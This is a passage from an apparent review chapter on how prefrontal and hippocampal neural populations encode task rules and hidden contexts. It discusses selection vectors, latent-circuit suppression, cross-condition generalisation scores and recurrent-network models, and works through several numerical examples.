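While the dots were on the screen, the activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two targets, as expected if the population were accumulating evidence. Motion and colour also moved the activity along their own axes, further when the evidence was stronger, but this shift had faded by the time the dots disappeared. Each of the choice, motion and colour axes had almost the same direction in both contexts. Context moved the activity along the fourth axis.

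Prefrontal activity still reflected the irrelevant evidence. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the activity further along the motion axis than intermediate motion that it was supposed to use. Yet the strong motion barely affected the monkey's choices, while the intermediate motion affected them a great deal. The size of the motion signal therefore doesn't determine whether it affects the choice, and these results are hard to reconcile with a filter that removes irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different method and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in the prefrontal code.

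Mante and colleagues rejected two more explanations, in which the rule turns either the motion axis towards the choice axis whenever motion matters, or the choice axis towards the motion axis. Both would require an axis to change direction between the two contexts, but in the recordings the axes did not change direction. For colour in monkey F, however, the data were too ambiguous to exclude early filtering.

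Some of the separation along the context axis could reflect what the monkey was looking at rather than the rule it was applying. The fixation point looked different in the two contexts and stayed on the screen until the monkey was allowed to respond.

### A line of stable states and a selection vector

If the evidence arrives in both contexts and the axes do not turn, something else must make the same input move the choice in one context but not the other. To look for a mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. Each unit received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two inputs that specified the context. The researchers trained the network to produce +1 or −1 at the end of each trial, without specifying how. The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, except that its sideways deflections lasted as long as the input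 did, whereas the monkeys' faded.

They then searched for the network's fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay unchanged when the sensory inputs are off. In each context, the fixed points lay close to a line along the choice axis. The network can rest anywhere on this line, so its position can store the evidence gathered so far. If a pulse of evidence pushes the activity off the line, the activity soon returns to it, so the line is called a line attractor. The motion and colour contexts have separate lines, which lie apart along the context axis and never exist at the same time.

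The activity need not land where it left. Close to a fixed point, the network behaves approximately like a linear system,

dr/dt = M r,

where r is the displacement from the fixed point and M is a matrix that describes how the units drive one another. Because M leaves displacements along the line unchanged, there is also a vector s for which s M = 0. It follows that the dot product s · r stays constant while the activity relaxes, since its rate of change is s M r = 0. A pulse i sets r = i at the start, and at the end only a displacement along the line remains. If s is scaled so that one unit along the line has a dot product of 1 with it, the final displacement is

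change in stored evidence = s · i.

Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. In their network, the line pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts, but the selection vector changed direction. In each context it was aligned with the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one.

In this numerical example, three coordinates give the activity's position on the choice, motion and colour axes. A motion pulse favouring target 1 adds (1, 2, 0), and a colour pulse favouring target 1 adds (1, 0, 2). Pulses favouring target 2 subtract the same amounts. The dot products are as follows.

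| | Motion pulse (1, 2, 0) | Colour pulse (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion context, s = (1, ½, −½) | 2 | 0 |
| Colour context, s = (1, −½, ½) | 0 | 2 |

In either context, a motion pulse immediately moves the activity one unit along the choice axis, to (1, 2, 0) in (choice, motion, colour) coordinates. Suppose the motion and colour coordinates then halve at every time step. In the motion context, the choice coordinate gains half of whatever the motion coordinate loses, so the activity goes to (1.5, 1, 0), then (1.75, 0.5, 0), and settles at (2, 0, 0). In the colour context, the choice coordinate loses that amount instead, so the activity goes through (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 0) back to (0, 0, 0), where it was before the pulse. The relaxation doubles the pulse's effect on the choice coordinate in the motion context and cancels it in the colour context, as Mante and colleagues saw when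 they gave their network brief pulses.

On a trial with three motion pulses favouring target 1 and four colour pulses favouring target 2, the pulses immediately push the state along the choice axis by 3 − 4 = −1 in both contexts. After relaxation, the total is 3 × 2 = 6 in the motion context and −4 × 2 = −8 in the colour context, so the same dots lead to opposite choices.

The context changes M, and with it the selection vector, without changing any of the network's connections. This is possible because the units are nonlinear. One unit's influence on another depends on the strength of the connection and on how steeply the sending unit's output rises with its input. The contextual input moves the units to different points on their input–output curves, making some more responsive and others less so. This is the nonlinear step between the rule and the response that the square code required.

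In this network, the rule acts as a separate control on shared machinery. The same connections and readout serve both contexts, and switching two inputs switches the task. But the researchers built in the separation at the input by giving the context its own input lines. Training added a way for that signal to redirect everything else. The experiment did not test whether changing the context signal in a monkey's brain would make the animal switch tasks.

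### Suppressing the irrelevant evidence

In an older explanation, the brain inhibits evidence that the current rule makes irrelevant. *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating* describes a model in which a context signal opens either the motion or the colour pathway into the decision circuit. The model fits a monkey's choices on this kind of task, including the slight influence of the irrelevant feature, so behaviour alone can't show whether the brain uses a selection vector or a gate.

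Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, argue that the prefrontal recordings point to suppression after all, and that regression had hidden it. Regression looks for directions that correlate with each variable, with no account of how the variables influence one another. Langdon and Engel instead fitted the activity with a small circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. If y is the activity of all the recorded units and x the activity of the eight nodes, then

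y = Q x and dx/dt = −x + f(w x + v u),

where u is the task input, w holds the connections among the nodes, v holds the input connections, and f sets negative values to zero. Q spreads each node over many neurons. The fitting procedure chooses Q and the connections so that the circuit reproduces the recordings and also makes the right choices. Every neuron may be a mixture of all eight nodes even though the circuit between the nodes is simple.

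Langdon and Engel first applied this method to a trained recurrent network of 50 units whose mixed responses resembled those of prefrontal neurons. The fitted circuit's eight nodes accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. In this circuit, the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. The fit used only the network's activity, but because the network was artificial, they could check the fitted circuit against the network's actual connections. Those connections, projected onto the directions in Q, closely matched the fitted circuit (correlation 0.89).

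The researchers also intervened on the full network. Weakening one connection between two nodes of the small circuit corresponds to a small, patterned change across the full network's connections. When they made the change that weakens inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as the circuit predicted. A researcher who knew the pattern could therefore weaken the rule's effect on one kind of evidence, even though no single unit or connection stored the rule. This is direct evidence that the rule's influence in a trained network is at least partly functionally separable. The researchers repeated the fit on 200 networks trained from different random starting points. The circuits fell into three clusters that differed in how evenly they balanced left and right evidence, but all of them used suppression.

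Langdon and Engel then refitted the recordings from monkeys A and F. Along the axes of the eight-node circuit, the monkeys' motion and colour signals were significantly weaker when irrelevant. When the researchers removed the connections between the nodes, making the model more like regression, most of this suppression disappeared. The same data can therefore show irrelevant signals as suppressed or largely unsuppressed, depending on the method.

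To find out which representation of motion affects behaviour, they returned to the trained network and compared two motion axes. Along the first, which came from a linear decoder trained to read out the motion, the motion signal was strong whether or not motion was relevant. Along the second, which came from the eight-node circuit, motion was suppressed when it was irrelevant. Pushing the activity along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices on motion trials. An equal push along the decoder's axis had little effect, so that axis resembles the neuron in the earlier example that fires at exactly r but connects to nothing that moves the hand.

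This is a good reason to distrust decoder axes, but it is less conclusive evidence about the monkeys. The eight-node circuit accounts for only 11.0% of the total variance in monkey A's activity and 7.0% in monkey F's, although such recordings contain much activity unrelated to the task. A small circuit that has to perform the task may also tend towards suppression whatever data it is fitted to. Langdon and Engel tested this by shuffling the neural responses between conditions and refitting. The new circuits still performed the task, but their connections varied more than those of circuits fitted to the real responses, so the recordings do constrain the fitted circuit.

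Error trials also offer some support. When the two features pointed to different targets and a monkey chose wrongly, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed than on correct trials, as expected if suppression keeps irrelevant evidence out of the choice. But the wrong choice on these trials is also the one the irrelevant feature favours, so any trace of the choice on the motion or colour axis would inflate the irrelevant signal on errors and shrink it on correct trials. Langdon and Engel report that correlation with choice does not explain the overall suppression. The errors may still have both resulted from a stronger irrelevant signal and contributed to it.

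### Two descriptions of one threshold

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks and regard it as a local description of the same inhibition. When the context pushes a unit far enough below its threshold, a small pulse of input can't make it fire, so the unit passes nothing on. If we track firing rates, the rule therefore seems to weaken the input. But the total input to each unit, before the threshold is applied, includes the pulse at full strength in both contexts, so by that measure the rule seems to change how the units drive one another.

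Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, point out that Mante and colleagues had analysed their network in the second way, which could not have revealed a change in the input for the kind of inputs they used. Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis using firing rates on 1,000 newly trained networks. Most still relied mainly on the selection vector, so the original conclusion about trained networks largely held. The conclusion about brains is harder to draw, because networks that Pagan and colleagues built by hand to use any mixture of mechanisms they chose all produced average trajectories like those recorded from the monkeys.

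Their argument starts from the dot product. A piece of evidence counts for more when it is relevant if s · i is larger then than when it is irrelevant. Writing Δ for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average, the difference in effect is

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues split the change in the input into a part along the choice axis and a part at right angles to it. Here is how each of the three routes can give a motion pulse an effect of 2 when motion is relevant and 0 when it is not, using the coordinates of the earlier example.

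| What the rule changes | Pulse when relevant | Pulse when irrelevant | Selection vector when relevant | Selection vector when irrelevant | Immediate push along the choice axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, ½, −½) | (1, −½, ½) | 1 in both contexts |
| Input, at right angles to the choice axis | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, ½) | (1, ½, ½) | 0 in both contexts |
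| Input, along the choice axis | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, ½) | (1, ½, ½) | 2 when relevant, 0 when not |

An experiment could test the differences in the last column. If the rule changes the input along the choice axis, the two contexts differ as soon as the pulse arrives. With the other two routes, the difference starts at zero and grows as the activity relaxes. Measuring this requires brief pulses with precisely known timing, which a continuous display of dots does not provide.

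Pagan and colleagues therefore trained rats on a version of the task with sounds. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of short pulses, each from the left or the right and either high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials it had to turn towards the side that had played more pulses, and in others it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas in seven rats. As in the monkeys, the neurons' activity clearly reflected the irrelevant feature. The choice axes in the two contexts were almost parallel, with an average angle of 1.6 degrees between them.

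In some rats, the effect of a pulse differed between the contexts almost immediately, and in others the difference built up slowly. Even within one rat, the result for location didn't predict the result for pitch. Pagan and colleagues predicted that how quickly the difference developed would affect behaviour. If it develops slowly, the rat has no time to discount an irrelevant pulse that arrives just before it commits to a choice, so the context should matter less for late pulses than for early ones. If it is immediate, the timing of the pulse shouldn't matter. They measured the neural effect with pulses from the first half of each stimulus and the behavioural effect with pulses from the second half, so that the two measures came from separate data. The measures were strongly correlated in the predicted direction (r = −0.73). This correlation supports the common assumption that position on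 the choice axis drives the animal's choice, but doesn't prove it.

However, the pulse test doesn't settle the dispute between the selection-vector and suppression accounts. Pagan and colleagues place the network of Mante and colleagues at one extreme, where only the selection vector changes, and the idealised circuit of Langdon and Engel at another, where only the input changes, at right angles to the choice axis. Both models predict a difference that grows from zero, so telling them apart requires estimating the selection vector in each context. Nobody can observe that vector directly in an animal.

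Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two models to the monkey recordings, one in which the context changed the dynamics within the prefrontal cortex and another in which it subtly changed the inputs. Both fitted equally well, so this modelling also did not show which mechanism the monkeys used.

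Recordings from earlier brain areas can rule out one version of suppression. Mante and colleagues recorded from area MT, a visual area that processes motion, in monkey A and found no consistent effect of context on firing. They cite two experiments with similar tasks that also found none. If the brain filtered out irrelevant motion in MT, firing there should have changed with context. But in Langdon and Engel's circuit, the inhibition acts among signals that are all present in the prefrontal recordings, so a lack of filtering in MT is not evidence against that circuit.

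In all of these accounts, evidence reaches a decision process that the two rules share, and the current rule determines how far the evidence moves that process. The accounts are therefore more alike on whether the goal is separable than the dispute suggests, but they differ on where an intervention would have to act. If the rule inhibits sensory signals, an experimenter could restore the ignored evidence by reversing the inhibition. If it reshapes the network's dynamics, adding more of the ignored evidence would have no effect, because the network would discard it again. If individual animals solve the task differently, an intervention that works in one rat could fail in another that performs equally well.

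### Three tasks built from shared parts

Motion and colour judgements share a choice axis, but an animal with only two rules might have learned a special arrangement for that pair. A stronger test is whether several tasks reuse the same parts in different combinations. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three tasks with shared components, such as judging a stimulus's colour or making a particular kind of response.

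Reusing components across tasks would greatly reduce how much a brain has to learn. To handle every combination of ten kinds of judgement and ten kinds of response, it would need 100 separate mappings if each task had its own, but only 20 shared parts plus a way to connect them. Artificial networks trained on many tasks at once reuse components, which is part of the reason researchers look for reuse in the brain.

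Tafazoli and colleagues found that the same subspaces carried sensory and motor information in different tasks, and that each task engaged the subspaces it needed. The monkeys had to work out which task they were doing, and their belief determined which subspaces were engaged. The review *Cognitive Control*, evidently describing the same experiment, adds that the shared subspaces generalised best across tasks in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

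If the step in activity space from red to green is the same in two tasks, the four combinations of task and colour form a parallelogram, and the same readout can identify the task from either red or green stimuli, as in the square code. If one task engages the colour subspace only weakly, its red and green points move closer together and the parallelogram becomes a trapezium, but the two colour steps still point the same way. Sharing sensory directions between tasks therefore makes it easier for the rule to have an abstract format, provided the sharing is close to exact.

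Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing a rule that acts as a separate control on machinery used for other purposes. The monkey also has to infer the task, so it forms a signal that no single picture on the screen provides. Mante and colleagues showed their monkeys which rule applied, so their context signal could partly be a response to the sight of the cue. The result cannot establish that the monkey's belief about the task selects the subspaces, because belief and engagement would also change together over the trials after a switch if both followed the monkey's growing experience of the new task.

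Other experiments also suggest that the brain engages shared parts selectively. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex of animals that compared pairs of tones, in which memory signals from different stages of the task shared a subspace. Animals performed better when the overlap was greater, and the shared subspace was absent when they listened to the tones passively. *Cognitive Control* recounts that volunteers given a new combination of known stimuli, rules and responses can answer correctly on the first trial. Classifiers trained on brain scans of the lateral prefrontal cortex recognised the components in both familiar and new combinations.

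Different tasks do not always share the whole code for location. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* analysed three tasks. Two required attention to a location, and one required remembering a location and then looking at it. Activity in the frontal eye field encoded task identity along two separate directions, one distinguishing the attention tasks from the memory task and the other distinguishing the two attention tasks from each other. But a further component depended on task and location together, and the best readout of location differed between tasks. Changing the task signal without changing this component would leave part of the location code set for the old task.

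## A hidden context, and readouts that carry over to new conditions

The monkeys that judged motion or colour could see which rule applied, but Bernardi and colleagues removed the cue from nearly all trials. They taught two monkeys two sets of instructions for the same four images, then switched between the sets every 50 to 70 trials without warning. A monkey had to work out from the results of its own responses which set was in force. Each set is a "context", and the context is the goal information in this experiment. (A coloured frame gave the context away on about one trial in ten, and the researchers left those trials out of their analyses.)

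On each trial the monkey held down a button while one of the four images appeared for half a second. It had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drop of liquid. Correct responses to the other two earned nothing but avoided a time-out and a repeat of the same trial. When the context switched, the correct response reversed for every image, but the reward changed for only two of them. The example assignment below has this structure, with letters standing in for the images.

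| Image | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | release, liquid | hold, liquid |
| B | hold, liquid | release, nothing |
| C | hold, nothing | release, liquid |
| D | release, nothing | hold, nothing |

The eight cells are the eight conditions of the experiment, and they cover every combination of context, action and value (whether a correct response earns liquid) exactly once. A monkey that released the button and got liquid could therefore be in either context. Identifying the context requires knowing both the action and the image. The correct response is to release the button for images A and D in context 1 and for B and C in context 2, so this is the exclusive-or problem again.

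On the first trial after a switch the monkeys did worse than chance, since they were still following the old instructions. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, because one or more surprises had changed what they expected of the remaining images. Their accuracy then settled at about 90%. Bernardi and colleagues caution that a monkey that had memorised a huge table of possible trial sequences could do the same without any notion of context.

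After the monkeys had mastered the task, the researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, a region of the temporal lobe important for forming new memories; 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe. As in the memory experiments, they pooled neurons from many sessions.

### Scoring a readout on conditions left out of its training

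Context, value and action are three of the 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two equal groups, and most of the others have no name. Bernardi and colleagues scored all 35 in the same way to test whether the named variables stood out from arbitrary groupings, which a count of decodable groupings could not show.

To measure cross-condition generalisation for context, an analyst leaves out one condition from each context, say image A in context 1 and image B in context 2. The analyst trains a linear decoder to distinguish the other three conditions of context 1 from the other three of context 2, then tests it on the two left out. The score is the average accuracy over all 16 (4 × 4) ways to choose the left-out pair.

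The averaging matters when there are few conditions. In the square code, a rule decoder trained on two corners that share a picture classifies the other two corners perfectly. If it is trained on opposite corners instead (rule 0 with picture 0 and rule 1 with picture 1), the remaining corners lie exactly on its boundary, and their classification depends on noise. The average over the four possible training pairs is 0.75, the score Bernardi and colleagues give for a variable that defines one side of a square. The exclusive-or scores zero, because whichever edge of the square the decoder is trained on, the labels on the opposite edge are reversed. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, context, value and action all score 1, because any three corners from each of two opposite faces are enough to place the boundary midway between them.

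The parallelism score measures the same tendency without a decoder. Take the average activity pattern f for each condition, and pair every condition on one side of a split with a condition on the other. Each pair gives a step of length one,

v = (f₁ − f₂) / |f₁ − f₂|,

which is the direction in activity space that distinguishes the two. Four pairs give four steps, and the score is the average cosine of the angles between them. Because nobody knows in advance which conditions belong together, Bernardi and colleagues compute this average for all 24 possible pairings and keep the highest.

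In the three-neuron code, switching from rule 0 to rule 1 changes the activity by (1, 1, 0) with picture 0 and by (1, 1, g) with picture 1, where g is the strength of the nonlinear neuron. The cosine between these two changes is √(2 / (2 + g²)), which is 1 when the nonlinear neuron is silent, 0.82 at g = 1 and 0.58 at g = 2. In the code with one neuron per condition, the cosine is 0.

A high parallelism score usually predicts good generalisation but does not guarantee it. Suppose rule 1 always adds one unit to a neuron's firing and picture 1 adds three. The change between rules is the same for both pictures, so the parallelism is exact. With picture 0 the neuron fires at 0 or 1, and a decoder trained on those trials puts its threshold at one half. But the neuron fires at 3 or 4 with picture 1, so the decoder classifies every one of those trials as rule 1. Bernardi and colleagues also warn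 that noise can tilt the decoder's boundary away from the direction that the average patterns suggest.

Both scores need a baseline. For the parallelism score and for ordinary decoding, the researchers shuffled the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron. For cross-condition generalisation they used a more demanding baseline, moving the eight average patterns to random positions with the same overall spread and keeping much of the structure of the noise around each. A decoder can typically still read the context from random positions, so a variable that beats this baseline is more than just decodable. The researchers counted a variable as being in an abstract format if its score was more than two standard deviations from chance. One or two of the 35 splits might pass that threshold by luck, but they had registered their interest in context, value and action beforehand.

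### Before and after the image

The first analysis covered the 900 milliseconds ending 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. These areas do not respond to the image that early, so the activity could reflect only what the monkey carried over from the previous trial, including the context. The second analysis covered the next 900 milliseconds, in which the monkey decided what to do. Nearly all of the 35 splits were decodable in both periods, but far fewer were abstract. The results for the named variables follow.

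| Variable | Area | Before the image (previous trial) | After the image (current trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Hippocampus | abstract | abstract |
| | Dorsolateral prefrontal | abstract | at chance |
| | Anterior cingulate | abstract | very weak |
| Value | All three areas | abstract | abstract |
| Action | Hippocampus | at chance | abstract |
| | Dorsolateral prefrontal and anterior cingulate | abstract | abstract |

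Both prefrontal areas therefore represented the hidden context in an abstract format while the monkey waited, even though the four conditions of a context share no image, action or reward. The conditions are linked only by their tendency to occur near one another in time. Neurons that responded to a single variable were rare, and the abstract format did not rely especially on them. For this task at least, neurons that mix the goal with other variables can together represent it in a form that a single readout can use across conditions.

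The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did not keep the context in this format once the image was on the screen. An ordinary decoder could still read the context there with an accuracy of about 0.9, roughly the same as in the anterior cingulate cortex before the image. But the cingulate decoder carried over to new conditions with an accuracy of about 0.8, while the dorsolateral decoder did no better than chance. Ordinary decoding accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

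Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the context loses its abstract format because the neurons must combine it nonlinearly with the image to choose an action. They could not test this directly because the action became decodable almost as soon as the image did, leaving too short an interval to analyse. The longer window they used mixes activity from during the decision with activity from after it.

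There may also be a simpler geometrical reason. Any two of the context, the action and the pairing of images (A and D against B and C) determine the third by exclusive-or. If the activity after the image forms roughly a square, with the image pairing along one side and the action along the other, each context occupies two opposite corners, and a readout of context cannot generalise to new conditions. A slight bend in the square would keep the context decodable. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as a squeezed cube, although they do not offer it as the explanation for the dorsolateral result. On this account the population still tracks the goal, but the sides of the square represent the image pairing and the action, perhaps because these are more useful for the next stage of processing.

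### A cube with its corners pushed out

A readout is easier to reuse in new conditions when neural activity has few dimensions, but flexible responding benefits from many. In the early period, the shattering dimensionality (the average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits of the conditions) was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate. After the image appeared, it rose to between 0.88 and 0.89. The same populations also generalised for several variables at once, which seems to require the activity patterns for the conditions to lie at the corners of a cube.

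The eight corners of a perfect cube whose three directions stand for context, value and action can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A flat boundary can fully separate the groups in only seven of these splits. Three of them divide opposite faces, and the other four divide a corner and its three neighbours from the remaining corners.

Adding eight neurons, each firing at one unit in a different condition and silent in the rest, moves every corner one unit in its own direction. A readout can then separate any four conditions from the other four by adding the activity of the first group's extra neurons and subtracting that of the second's. The result is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, so a threshold of zero works for all 35 splits. A context decoder trained on six of the conditions still classifies the other two correctly, because the ten-unit step between the contexts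 is much larger than the one-unit distortion.

Noise obscures such arbitrary splits much more than the context, because each condition lies only 1/√8, or about 0.35 units, from the boundary of an arbitrary split but about five units from the context boundary. If each neuron's firing varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, a decoder reads both almost without error. With a standard deviation of 1, the accuracy of this readout on the arbitrary splits drops to roughly 64%, but the decoder still reads the context almost without error. The same population can therefore look nearly factorised in a noisy recording and high-dimensional in a clean one.

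Bernardi and colleagues found that their recordings fit a distorted cube but not a plain one. To test the plain cube, they built artificial populations with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and adjusted the lengths of its sides to match the measured generalisation scores for context, value and action. They generated 100 such populations for each area and period. In every case, the real shattering dimensionality was higher than in all 100, by more than ten times the spread between the artificial values.

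A clustered geometry doesn't explain the results either. If the activity patterns for each context clustered together, context would generalise well, but no other variable could be decoded. Testing only for clustering would have revealed an abstract representation of context in the hippocampus but not in either prefrontal area.

### What happened on error trials

If the format in which the brain represents the context matters for behaviour, it should deteriorate when the monkey makes a mistake. Bernardi and colleagues trained decoders on correct trials and tested them on errors, using neural activity from before the image appeared. Cross-condition generalisation for the context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding of the context did not change significantly. They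 take this as a sign that the geometry created during learning relates specifically to performance.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas, so in the prefrontal areas the two kinds of drop were almost the same size, but the uncertainty was about three times as large for ordinary decoding. The monkeys made few errors, and some conditions had only two or three error trials for a given neuron. The data support some kind of loss of context information before errors, but they cannot show that the abstract format broke down while the information itself survived.

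They also cannot show that the loss caused the errors, since drowsiness might have caused both. The comparison still bears more directly on goal information than the error analysis of the recall experiment, where the task never changed.

### Networks that acquire the format

Backpropagation can produce a similar geometry even when the training objective doesn't specify it. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In the last hidden layer, a decoder could read all 35 splits of the digits into two equal groups, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. Only the decoders for parity and magnitude, the two splits the network had to report, generalised to left-out digits.

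The exercise validates the measure because it picked out the right variables when the researchers knew the answer. It also suggests that some variables become abstract because the output requires them, as it did in this network. The context in the monkeys' task is a harder case because no output directly indicates it. The researchers therefore trained a second network by reinforcement learning on a simulated version of the task. In a considerable fraction of the training runs, the last layer represented the hidden context in an abstract format just before the image appeared, along with value and action. In the other runs it did not, despite the same training procedure. A network can thus learn to represent its current goal in a reusable form without being told what the goal is, but this does not happen reliably.

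### Inference in the human hippocampus

The monkeys had practised for so long before the recordings that the data could not show how the format arises. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) studied people instead in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. Their 17 patients had electrodes in their brains to monitor epileptic seizures, and volunteered to play a similar game in hospital. Each image had a correct response, left or right, and a reward of 5 or 25 cents, and both depended on a hidden context. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons across six brain areas, according to its own account of the work, *The shape of our thoughts*.

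Patients learned to infer the change of context in some sessions but not in others. Hippocampal neurons represented the context and the images in an abstract format only in the sessions where they did. The resulting hippocampal geometry was similar whether patients had discovered the structure by trial and error or the experimenters had explained it to them, so a few sentences of instruction apparently had the same effect on the code as learning from feedback.

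The study found no such change in the amygdala, the ventral temporal cortex or the medial frontal cortex, which is the recorded area closest to the monkeys' anterior cingulate. Courellis and colleagues' claim is about several variables at once, so the medial frontal cortex could still hold one variable in an abstract format, or carry the context in a format that a decoder could read but not reuse in new conditions. They did not record from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where the monkeys' context signal had been abstract only before the image appeared.

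The patient recordings averaged about 500 neurons in each of six areas, which is comparable to the monkey recordings, so a shortage of cells is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better candidate is practice. The monkeys had mastered the task before the recordings began, whereas the patients learned it during their hospital stay and would lack a frontal format that takes a lot of repetition to develop. A difference between the species would produce the same result, and the two experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities.

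*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that activity in the ventral hippocampus of mice also separated two hidden contexts, which the animals could know only from the outcomes of past choices. It mentions a common presumption that the frontal cortex inherits its representations of context. If so, the abstract format in the monkeys' prefrontal areas before the image appeared might be copied from a signal built in other circuits, and the frontal cortex would contribute by mixing that signal with the image.

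### Two monkeys, one task, two geometries

Averaging over animals can hide how much the format varies between them. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, analysed two monkeys separately. On each trial a monkey looked at one of two targets. A visible cue signalled whether to stay with the target it had chosen on the previous trial or shift to the other. Each rule had two very different cues: a vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square meant "stay", and a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square meant "shift".

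Both monkeys were equally accurate. The researchers compared 205 dorsolateral prefrontal neurons from Monkey 1 with 188 from Monkey 2 in the last 300 milliseconds of the cue. In Monkey 1, the task-irrelevant shape of the cue had the highest cross-condition generalisation, while the rule was decodable but generalised no better than chance. In Monkey 2, the rule had the highest score. A linear decoder could not read the shape from Monkey 2's neurons, although a more elaborate analysis found that they still carried information about it. The upcoming response was abstract in both monkeys, but the previous response was not abstract in either.

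The correct response is the exclusive-or of the previous response and the rule. If the rule and the upcoming response form the sides of a square, the previous response must therefore lie on the diagonals, as it did in Monkey 2. This monkey had to combine the rule with a remembered response to choose a target, yet its rule signal stayed abstract throughout the cue period. Combining a rule with something else therefore does not always destroy the rule's abstract format.

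The monkeys differed partly in timing. Both came to represent the rule in an abstract, reusable form, but Monkey 1 did so later, after the cue had disappeared.

After seeing these neural results, the researchers returned to the behaviour and found that reaction times differed between the same groups of trials that the neurons distinguished. Monkey 1's reaction times differed between rectangles and squares, and Monkey 2's differed between stay and shift. The effects were small. A model that predicted reaction times from the rule, the shape and the previous response explained 12% of the variation in one monkey and 18% in the other, and the effect of the rule in Monkey 1 just missed significance, at p = 0.05. Fascianelli and colleagues acknowledge that they formed the hypothesis after seeing the neural data and that it rests on two animals.

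To see what might produce such a difference, they trained 80 recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on the same task, stopping each one when it reached at least 90% correct. The networks differed only in their random starting connections and the order of their trials. Networks that learned quickly tended to keep the shape of the cue as their strongest abstract variable, as in Monkey 1, because the inputs already kept shape separate. Those that needed longer tended to represent the rule more strongly, as in Monkey 2. Training length and the advantage of shape over rule had a correlation of −0.48, so training length accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that advantage. The networks' reaction times also correlated with their geometry (0.39).

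Monkey 2 had needed more training than Monkey 1 because it tended to repeat its previous choice. This fits, but with only two monkeys the match could be a coincidence. Pagan and colleagues had similarly found that different rats reached the same performance by different mechanisms.

### How general is the format in prefrontal cortex?

On this evidence, the abstract format is a state that prefrontal populations can enter, not a fixed property of how they encode goals. In two monkeys, these populations held a hidden context in the abstract format while the animals waited, but the dorsolateral cortex lost the format as they decided. A third monkey showed the format for a visible rule during the cue, and a fourth showed it only afterwards. In people, the medial frontal cortex did not show the format when the hippocampus did. The goal remained decodable in all the monkey recordings, so decodability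 is more general than the abstract format but less informative.

The timing of an attempt to change a goal signal could matter as much as the brain area it targets. Shifting neural activity by a fixed amount along the context direction would have roughly the same meaning in all conditions if done before the image appears, but not if done after. None of these experiments tested this.

These studies also leave open whether an abstract format helps an animal in a new situation, since only the decoders were tested on new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues propose teaching a trained monkey a new cue for each context, pairing it with only three of the four conditions, and then presenting the fourth. If the geometry survives the new learning, the monkey should respond correctly the first time. Fascianelli and colleagues make an equivalent prediction for their task, that Monkey 2 should learn new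 pictures for "stay" and "shift" faster than Monkey 1, but they did not test it.

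## How learning a rule changes the mixture

The monkeys in the hidden-context experiment had mastered their task before recording began, so the recordings can't show how the neural activity changed during learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques for about five weeks, starting on the first day the animals met a new rule. Prefrontal activity at first seemed to mix everything on the screen at random, but the distinctions that mattered to the task came to dominate it.

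### A rule the monkeys only had to watch

On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle, then a square or a diamond. A reward followed blue with square and green with diamond, but not the other two pairs. Neither color nor shape alone predicted the reward, so this is the exclusive-or problem again. The shapes were also either narrow or broad, but their width never affected the reward.

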